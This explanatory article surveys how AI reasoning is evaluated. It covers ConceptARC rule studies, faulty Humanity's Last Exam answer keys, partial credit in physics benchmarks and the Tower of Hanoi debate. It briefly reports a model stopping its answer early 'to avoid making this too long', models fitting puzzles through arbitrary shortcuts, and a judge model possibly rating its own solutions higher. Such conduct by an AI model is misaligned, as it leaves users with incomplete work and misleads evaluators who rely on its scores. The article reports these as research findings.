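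The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, which the researchers count as 480 tasks.

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, giving each model one attempt per task. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a color. In the other version, the models received images. For comparison, they used unpublished data from a 2023 study in which people recruited online had solved the same tasks from images and explained their rules.

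The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. The examples below are for a puzzle in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects.

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | Fits the examples and uses the intended concept | Remove the topmost and bottommost colored regions (Claude) |
| Correct-unintended | Fits the examples but uses some other pattern | Sort the shapes by size, then by color code, and remove the first two (Gemini) |
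| Incorrect | Does not fit all the examples | Remove all the smallest objects (o3) |

One researcher labeled each rule and a second reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreements. When four team members independently labeled the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

### Too high in text, too low in images

At medium reasoning effort (a setting that limits how much a model writes before answering) and without Python, o3 produced the right grid on 77.1% of tasks in text but only 5.6% in images. Gemini's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 4.2% and Claude's from 60.2% to 5.2%. People got 73% right.

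The next table compares the share of correct grids with the share of correct-intended rules. The second share covers all tasks and combines the percentages that Beger and colleagues report separately for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model (medium effort) | Input | Correct grids | Correct-intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 77.1% | 54.6% |
| o3 | Images | 5.6% | 30.4% |
| o3 with Python | Text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
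| o3 with Python | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Python | Text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Python | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Python | Text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Python | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 and Gemini often produced the right grid without using the intended concept. Among o3's correct grids with Python, 20.9% came with an unintended rule and 6.3% with an incorrect one. For Gemini, the figures were 19.7% and 7.9%. Some of these rules relied on the arbitrary digits that encoded the colors. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3 recolored cells according to which color had the larger digit. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule works on all three test grids, but it would fail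 on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape filled more of its box than the others.

When the tasks were presented as images, the models often had the right idea but misread the picture. They got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colors. With Python available, the researchers found such visual errors in 49.1% of o3's responses, 59.7% of Claude's and 77.3% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 the most, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid.

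Claude's text results don't fit the claim that accuracy overstates competence in text. Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid, because 29.6% of its incorrect grids came with the intended rule. Some grids were also marked wrong only for their format. Without Python, Claude's text accuracy rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if grids with extra brackets or different separators count as correct.

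The comparison with people is less certain than the comparison between models. Only about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19%. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than it appears. The 2023 study also did not collect rules for incorrect grids, so its data can't show how often people understood a puzzle and then made a mistake.

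All these findings assume that the stated rule is related to how the model produced its grid. Beger and colleagues checked by hand whether each rule described the change in the model's grid, whether or not that grid was correct. After excluding unclear rules and invalid grids, they found a match in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of input. A grid can match its rule and still be wrong if the model misread the picture, so this check resembles follow-through marking. Even when the two match, the model could have found the grid in another way and written the rule afterwards.

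The labels also describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to a particular puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the text tasks three times, each model's rules got the same label all three times on only 54% to 56% of them.

### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

A few examples never determine a single rule, so a solver who finds a rule that fits all of them has arguably done what the puzzle asked. Beger and colleagues partly accept this, saying that unintended rules are not incorrect and only fail to match the humanlike abstractions the test was designed to measure. They also acknowledge that people might use the same shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colors, though nobody has tested this.

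However, unintended rules work much less well on new grids. The published percentages imply that o3, with text and Python, produced the right grid in 96% of cases where it stated an intended rule and 55% where it stated an unintended one. The figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude.

Another puzzle from the study shows how a rule can fit by coincidence. The solver has to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. If the row is 3, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 3, 8, the middle color is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

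This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the designers used the intended rule to make the answer key. A solver with a different rule that fits all the examples may produce a different grid and be marked wrong. When o3 was given the tasks as text and could use Python, 52.1% of its incorrect grids came with such a rule. Whether these are errors depends on whether the solver should have known which rule to prefer. ARC, the benchmark on which ConceptARC is based, assumes that solvers prefer simple rules built from basic ideas such as objects and shapes. By that standard, sorting shapes by an arbitrary color code is a poor choice even when it fits the examples.

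An evaluator can test whether a model depends on the codes by changing them. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and ? in two sets of ARC puzzles and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. On the first set, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder second set, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual digits during training. The test shows that the model depended on the encoding, but it can't separate the effect of losing numerical shortcuts from the effect of unfamiliar symbols.

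Testing each puzzle on more grids also helps to separate rules that happen to give the same answer on a single grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%.

Unintended rules could explain part of that difference, but so could mistakes in applying the right rule. If a model knew the right rule and applied it correctly to 90% of grids, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle and 58.3% with 24. At least for that model, three examples were rarely enough to learn the intended rule.

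### A 38% mismatch

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a study presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, automated the comparison between understanding and correctness. One model attempted 160 ConceptARC tasks three times each. A separate judge model read only the reasoning trace and scored how well the solver had understood the concept. The judge's score disagreed with the correctness of the answer in 38% of the 480 evaluations. This figure includes both right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with sound understanding.

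The measured 38% mismatch also includes the judge's own mistakes. If these mistakes were random, the true mismatch would be 33% with a judge that was wrong 15% of the time, or 26% with one wrong 25% of the time. Beger and colleagues' hand-assigned labels give a mismatch of 23% for o3 in text and 28% in images, both with Python. The two studies define understanding differently, so the difference doesn't show that the judge was wrong. The workshop study also found 34% inconsistency across repeated attempts, which is another reason not to conclude much from a single mismatch.

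### When the answer key is wrong

Faulty reference answers are common in at least one well-known benchmark. Yeadon and colleagues, who studied how well models check physics reasoning, reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A solver who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%.

They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One question uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to N, the number of loading cycles it survives. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. If stress is proportional to N^(−0.1), which is typical for metals, choosing 10⁶ makes the calculated stress 26% higher. A model that made this choice would be marked wrong even if its reasoning had no errors.

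In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked each question and its answer. Several models also attempted each question up to eight times, so that reviewers could look closely at those where models and people strongly disagreed. The team accepted 668 questions as released and revised 1,143. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, because settling them would require rarer expertise or assumptions the questions don't state. Some of the revised questions had problems in the wording or the reference solution rather than the answer key.

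Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. The method could account for some of that gain, because models also proposed corrections, which might have moved some answer keys toward the answers models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but the auditors work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so an independent check would be useful.

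An easier way to find faulty keys is to check the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed each multiple-choice statistics question on which no more than one model was marked correct, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high school exam. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. But this approach misses any wrong key that matches a mistake most models make, because those models are marked correct.

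A faulty item may have little effect on the average score. Beger and colleagues found a misplaced cell in an example from one ConceptARC puzzle, and leaving out that puzzle raised o3's text accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.6%. Faulty answer keys matter more on very hard benchmarks, where models get few questions right and a few points can change the order of the top models.

### Does partial credit change the ranking?

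*HiPhO* (2025), a physics olympiad benchmark, gives each solution the higher of its answer score and its step score. A right answer therefore gets full marks however it was reached, and the step score can raise the mark only when the answer is wrong.

*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports answer and process scores separately for 18 models on 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems. A judge model divides each solution into key steps and gives each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. The judge grades the model's own derivation, not its resemblance to the reference solution. The process score is the average over the steps, averaged across three judges.

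| Model | Answer accuracy (rank) | Process score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.2 | 33.7% (1) | 47.6% (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% (2) | 49.6% (1) |
| o3-mini | 26.2% (3) | 43.9% (3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% (4) | 42.6% (4) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8% (5) | 41.4% (5) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 20.0% (tied 6) | 32.7% (10) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.0% (tied 6) | 36.8% (tied 6) |

Partial credit swapped the top two models and moved Kimi-K2-Thinking down from a tie for sixth to tenth. The rest of the order changed little. The swap at the top is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the three judges. If it rated its own solutions 6 points higher than a neutral judge would, its average would rise by 2 points, which is its entire lead over Grok. The half marks probably helped Claude too, because the judges called 46% of its flawed steps partly correct, the highest share of any model.

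The rule for awarding partial credit can also change a model's standing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, studied a national exam in Vietnam that has questions with four true-or-false statements each. Getting one, two, three or four statements right earns 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but got all four right on only 81.0% of the questions. On the 2025 history exam, the official rule placed it at the 77th percentile of human candidates, while proportional credit would have placed it at the 90th. The statements are separate items rather than steps in an argument, but anyone who grades steps also has to decide how much credit to give an incomplete solution.

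### What 100 wrong answers had in common

A higher process score doesn't mean that most wrong answers hide good reasoning. Xu and colleagues classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers by their main cause:

- 31% misunderstood the physical situation.
- 25% misapplied a physical law.
- 18% had a mistake in algebra or symbols.
- 13% had an incomplete derivation.
- 8% misread the geometry or the diagram.
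- 6% had a purely numerical error.

The algebraic and numerical mistakes, about a quarter of the failures, are the closest to slips. Nearly two-thirds came from setting up the problem wrongly. (The published percentages add up to 101.) In one setup error, the model took "rope tension is zero" to mean the whole system was in free fall, and missed one of the two correct solutions. Follow-through marking would still give credit for correct algebra after such a mistake, although the model had analyzed the wrong physical situation.

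Solutions that went wrong only at the last step were rare. They were most common for Claude Opus 4.6, at 7.8%, and the error was usually in a substitution, a sign or the final simplification. Weaker models seldom reached the last step without a mistake.

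## Did models fail the Tower of Hanoi or decline to write it out?

The answer to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a solution path. The solver has to list every move, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading models fail the puzzle completely once it is large enough, and suggested that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit. Critics replied that the models had a correct method and just stopped before writing out the full list.

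### The puzzle

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 disks have to go to the middle peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the others move on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then M(1) = 1 and

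M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, 8 disks take 255, and 10 disks take 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, but the method stays the same.

### The collapse that Apple reported

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a line with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
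- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The researchers tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write a long trace before answering. They compared the first two with similar models that answer without one. They analyzed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move and accepted solutions even if they used more moves than necessary.

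On small puzzles, the standard models matched or outperformed the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

The reasoning traces grew with the size of the puzzle, then became shorter near the collapse, even though most were well below the token limit. Models given a solution algorithm in the prompt still failed the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues argued that following a procedure should take much less work than devising one, so they saw the failures as a weakness in carrying out logical steps.

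The Checker Jumping result only weakly supports that argument. The algorithm in the prompt is to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm, by contrast, determines every move.

### Lawsen's reply

Lawsen (2025) responded within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply made three main objections.

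The first explanation was that some models had stopped on purpose. A Twitter user who repeated the Tower of Hanoi test had posted an output that included the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." An automatic grader scores such an answer zero, the same as a list with an illegal move.

The second was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The third was that models did well when they could answer in a shorter form. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The full list would have 32,767 moves, but the models answered in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without giving a figure and acknowledges running too few trials for a strong statistical result.

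Lawsen also pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any valid solution, which was all the simulator required. The prompt in the revised version of Apple's paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, the list of moves would take about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a complete answer for 13 disks would not fit within the 64,000-token limit. The prompt also told models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in the trace. With 12 disks, a model that wrote the list even once in the trace would exceed the limit when it repeated the list in its answer. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the results for more than 12 disks.

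But the list for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed before 9 disks, far below the limit, and suggests that they stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

With 8 and 10 disks, the models mostly made mistakes rather than declining to finish. A model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 for 8 disks and around move 100 of the 1,023 for 10 disks.

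In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the model had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about 8. Its average response also became shorter on the largest puzzles, so the length of the full answer can't be the only reason models write less on hard puzzles.

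The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair did worse, with problems starting at 4 disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

### River crossings with no solution

A boat for two can take at most three actor-agent pairs across the river, and a boat for three can take at most five. A boat for four is enough for any number. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with six or more pairs, so every attempt at those puzzles had to score zero. Like scores from a wrong answer key, these zeros don't measure the solver's ability. Lawsen says the models lost marks for recognizing that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model recognizing this.

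The revised version of Apple's paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It explains that larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem, but it does not plainly say that the original versions were unsolvable. The researchers point out that the models they tested mostly failed starting at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings.

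Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results from Apple's when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, and it reliably solved puzzles when the boat held four, even with 100 pairs. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has few valid solutions. The early failures that Apple reported therefore don't generalize to all reasoning models, even those from the same year.

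The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy to plan. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Each actor stays with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rules. The solution takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings, not many fewer than the 255 moves for 8 disks. Gemini 2.5 Pro can evidently write a correct list of that length when the pattern is simple enough.

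### What a program shows

The standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is only a few lines long. To move n disks, it calls itself to move the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disk, and calls itself again to move the n − 1 back on top. Programming courses often use it to teach recursion, so a model could reproduce it from its training data without working anything out.

Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing tools. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. They think allowing tools would be more informative when no known program solves the problem and the model has to devise one.

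Recalling a standard method is a legitimate way to solve a problem. A correct program is good evidence that the model can produce a valid procedure for any number of disks. But it doesn't show that the model could have invented the procedure, or that the model can follow it for 255 moves, because a computer runs the program.

Changing the rules can make recall less useful. If disks can move only between neighboring pegs, the standard program makes illegal moves, and the shortest solution takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves. This variant is also well known, so a real test would need a less familiar one.

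*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers train a model further to "unlearn" a known algorithm, then give it the kind of problem that the algorithm solves. In one example, a small Qwen model that had unlearned Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm first tried a slower method, which ran out of time. It then considered borrowing an idea from an algorithm for a related problem. Success would be evidence of invention, provided the training had really removed the model's knowledge of the algorithm.

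### Small errors over many moves

Even a very accurate solver will often fail a long puzzle. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
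| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so accuracy can fall steeply even if the solver is equally reliable on every move.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, interpret steep falls differently. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, and found that accuracy often dropped by more than half once puzzles passed a certain size. They hypothesized that algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, while pattern matching would fail abruptly. But they also use the formula above, which predicts an abrupt fall on the Tower of Hanoi for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. The steepness of the fall therefore can't show which kind of reasoning a model uses.

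A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results well, though. A first mistake around move 50 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move, which would give a 53% chance of solving 5 disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 disks almost every time. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with 10. Its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

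Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation in which small errors build up as the model works through a long text. They focus on attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out the relevant parts of earlier text. In their account, the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to each model and prompt. These are a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, q. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

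accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here is how this compares with a constant error rate if both give 50% accuracy at 255 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating error (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 511 | 25% | 16% |

The second curve stays close to 100% for longer and then falls faster, which is closer to what Apple found.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not work, and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. They asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the formula fitted the results well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated random errors and not from a failure of reasoning. But a good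 fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

Models normally choose each token partly at random. To test whether this caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues had made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It then failed every attempt at 8 disks, whereas it had solved 18.2% with normal sampling, so random token choice didn't cause the collapse. But this test can't detect the kind of error that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which can make a wrong move the most probable one.

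### Planning and execution

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. They argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves, and that the failures came from execution.

A correct start is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems. The first 31 moves of the shortest 8-disk solution move the top 5 disks to another peg, so a model could get that far by repeating the solution to the 5-disk puzzle.

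Sinha and colleagues' own experiment isolates execution better. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But without a reasoning trace, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 steps.

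The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier answers. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more mistakes the models made next. Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer did not have this problem, so it is less likely to explain the failures of Apple's reasoning models. However, Apple's models wrote one long list instead of answering one step at a time.

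The researchers then measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add up in a single response with at least 80% accuracy:

- GPT-5: 2,176
- Claude Sonnet 4: 432
- Grok 4: 384
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 120

If a model's error rate is constant, it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s, where p is its accuracy per step. By this formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. Small differences in accuracy per step can therefore lead to large differences in how many steps a model can finish. These figures don't translate directly into numbers of disks, since adding a number is a different task from choosing a legal move.

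Researchers at EPFL and Apple found that planning and execution are harder to tell apart on the Tower of Hanoi. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the best strategy in the prompt and had models write the position of the disks after each move, which let them distinguish choosing the wrong move from recording its result wrongly. Most of o4-mini's mistakes were wrong choices. The strategy was a general rule, so the model still had to work out how to apply it to each position. An error in doing so could count as a failure of planning or of execution, depending on how detailed a plan has to be.

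### A million moves without a mistake

If the main problem is occasional errors, checking each move should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write a long reasoning trace. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. A program collected several answers to each prompt until one answer led by three votes. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more likely to be wrong.

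Suppose the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one. The chance that the correct answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of any mistake in the whole solution is then about 0.1%, whereas without voting a mistake would be practically certain.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time, voting will select it. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times.

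Their result shows that a small model can carry out a known strategy for a very long time if a program feeds it one move at a time and filters out its errors. It doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy, although the researchers note that models suggest this strategy most often when the prompt doesn't include one.

Voting worked much less well for Pushkin and Abbé on Checker Jumping. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini had at most an 8% chance of getting any particular move wrong. On large Checker Jumping puzzles, most moves were easy, but a few went wrong more than half the time. In those positions, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker when copying a long row of the same color, and extra votes reinforced the mistake.

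The two researchers' method, LEAD, also has the model predict several moves ahead from both the current and previous positions, and combines the predictions. The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle. None of the models could use tools.

| Model | Checkers of each color | Moves | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
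| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each color nearly every time but never solved the one with 15. A single hard position can matter more than the number of moves. In Apple's study, the models' accuracy had collapsed at 4 checkers of each color, or 24 moves, but those models had to write the whole solution in one response.

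### What each side got right

Shojaee and colleagues were right that the models failed and that a shortage of tokens was not the main reason. At 8 disks, the models had more than enough tokens and still made illegal moves, even with a suitable algorithm in the prompt. Anyone relying on these models to follow a long procedure unaided would have had the same problem.

The puzzle results don't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. A solver with a correct method and a small error rate would also fail on large puzzles, and a weaker kind of model solved the 20-disk puzzle once a program used voting to check its moves. The unsolvable river crossings should not have been in the test.

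Lawsen was right about those puzzles and that a model can have a valid procedure without being able to write out every move. Above 12 disks, the token limit made failure certain, so those results could not show whether a model would otherwise have made a mistake. But Lawsen was wrong to treat stopping early as the main explanation for the collapse at smaller sizes. The reply's program test is evidence that models can state the method, but it is too limited to show whether they recalled it or worked it out.

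## How can an evaluator tell a missing capability from a different choice of method?

In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, both sides accepted that the models had failed but disagreed about what the models could do. The same disagreement can arise over almost any test result, because a model may fail a task it can do or succeed by a method nobody expected. Evaluators can often narrow down the possible explanations by changing one thing about the test and running it again.

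### Two ways to underrate a model

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes evaluators make when they hold models to human standards without a good reason. Both lead evaluators to underestimate a model's competence, the ability behind its performance.

Millière and Rathkopf call the first mistake auxiliary oversight, which is assuming that a model must lack a competence if it fails a test of it. This assumption overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect the score but aren't part of the competence. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factors.

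An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires in addition to the capability being tested. To test a model's knowledge of English grammar, an evaluator can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence. The model then has to know the rule and also make and report a judgment about grammar. Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the two sentences, and the models often did better.

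A test-time computational bottleneck limits how much processing a model can do before it answers. One experimental model refines its internal state over an adjustable number of rounds. It was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, and had to complete it by naming what was too big. After a few rounds it favored "jars", but with more rounds it switched to the right answer, "glow sticks".

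Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another that could solve the problem. Researchers have studied this in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can develop a general method while it still has memorized answers from its training examples, and these interfere with the general method on new problems until further training removes them.

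The second mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model lacks real competence because it solves problems differently from people, even if it does as well as they do. Suppose a model adds by looking up sums in a table of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The table doesn't include 123 + 456, so the model isn't competent at addition. A model with a general algorithm would get that sum right, whether or not the algorithm resembles the one children learn at school. Millière and Rathkopf therefore judge competence by how general and flexible the computation is.

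By that standard, a strange method can still deserve a low mark. In the ConceptARC puzzles, the models' unintended rules produced the correct grid much less often than the intended rules did. This counts against the unintended rules regardless of how people solve the puzzles.

Some critics would not accept any amount of success as evidence. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes critics who think the way models succeed is incompatible with genuine cognition, some because they think models do little more than look up answers. Evaluators can test that claim with problems whose answers the model could not have looked up. But if the objection is only that a computer isn't a brain, no test could answer it. Millière and Rathkopf reject definitions of competence that include physical implementation, because such definitions would settle the question before anyone ran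 an experiment.

### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Their example is an imaginary man, Kevin, who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could get one vase right by luck, so having the ability requires reliable success. He might also do badly in a dark room without having lost the ability. This suggests that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt.

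That definition is too broad, because Kevin might be sorting the vases by how worn they are. If the forgeries in the test happen to be the most worn, he will get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries. A language model can succeed by the same kind of coincidence. If a prompt tells it to output 57 for every question and then asks for 23 + 34, it answers correctly without adding the numbers.

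Requiring that the model try to do the task rules out these cases, but it is hard to say what trying means for a model. Harding and Sharadin don't want to assume that models have intentions. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task. They suggest a two-part test:

- The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding should answer 58.
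- The output should stay the same when the change doesn't matter, as when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34".

The model that always outputs 57 fails the first part. A model can pass both parts and still give wrong answers. For example, a model that doesn't carry the 1 would answer 52 to 27 + 35 and 53 to 28 + 35. Its answers depend on the numbers in the right way, so it is attempting addition, and its errors are evidence that it can't add reliably.

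Harding and Sharadin turn this into a procedure. The evaluator gives the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards every output that was not an attempt. The model has the capability if its remaining attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions.

An evaluator could abuse the procedure by discarding every failure as a lack of effort. Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to decide in advance how to test whether a model is trying, and they warn against drawing conclusions when it tries on only a narrow range of questions. They acknowledge that the test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for example, any change to the text may change the task. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question to rule out a memorized answer. Sometimes an evaluator may have to examine a model's internal computation to find out what it is doing.

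Developmental psychologists faced a similar problem with children. In a 1967 experiment by John Flavell and colleagues, six- and seven-year-olds had to remember a series of pictures. Some repeated the names to themselves and others did not. When the experimenters told the second group to repeat the names, those children remembered about as well as the first group. Flavell called this a production deficiency, meaning that a child can use a strategy and benefit from it but doesn't do so unprompted. It differs from being unable to use the strategy and from using it without benefit. Many of the children stopped repeating the names once they no longer had to.

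### Tests that separate the explanations

The same approach works for language models. Each test below changes one feature of the original task.

| Test | What success suggests | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Change the output format | The old format hid at least part of the ability | The format was not the main obstacle |
| Raise the reasoning budget | The model needed more room to work | The ability is missing, or the budget is still too small |
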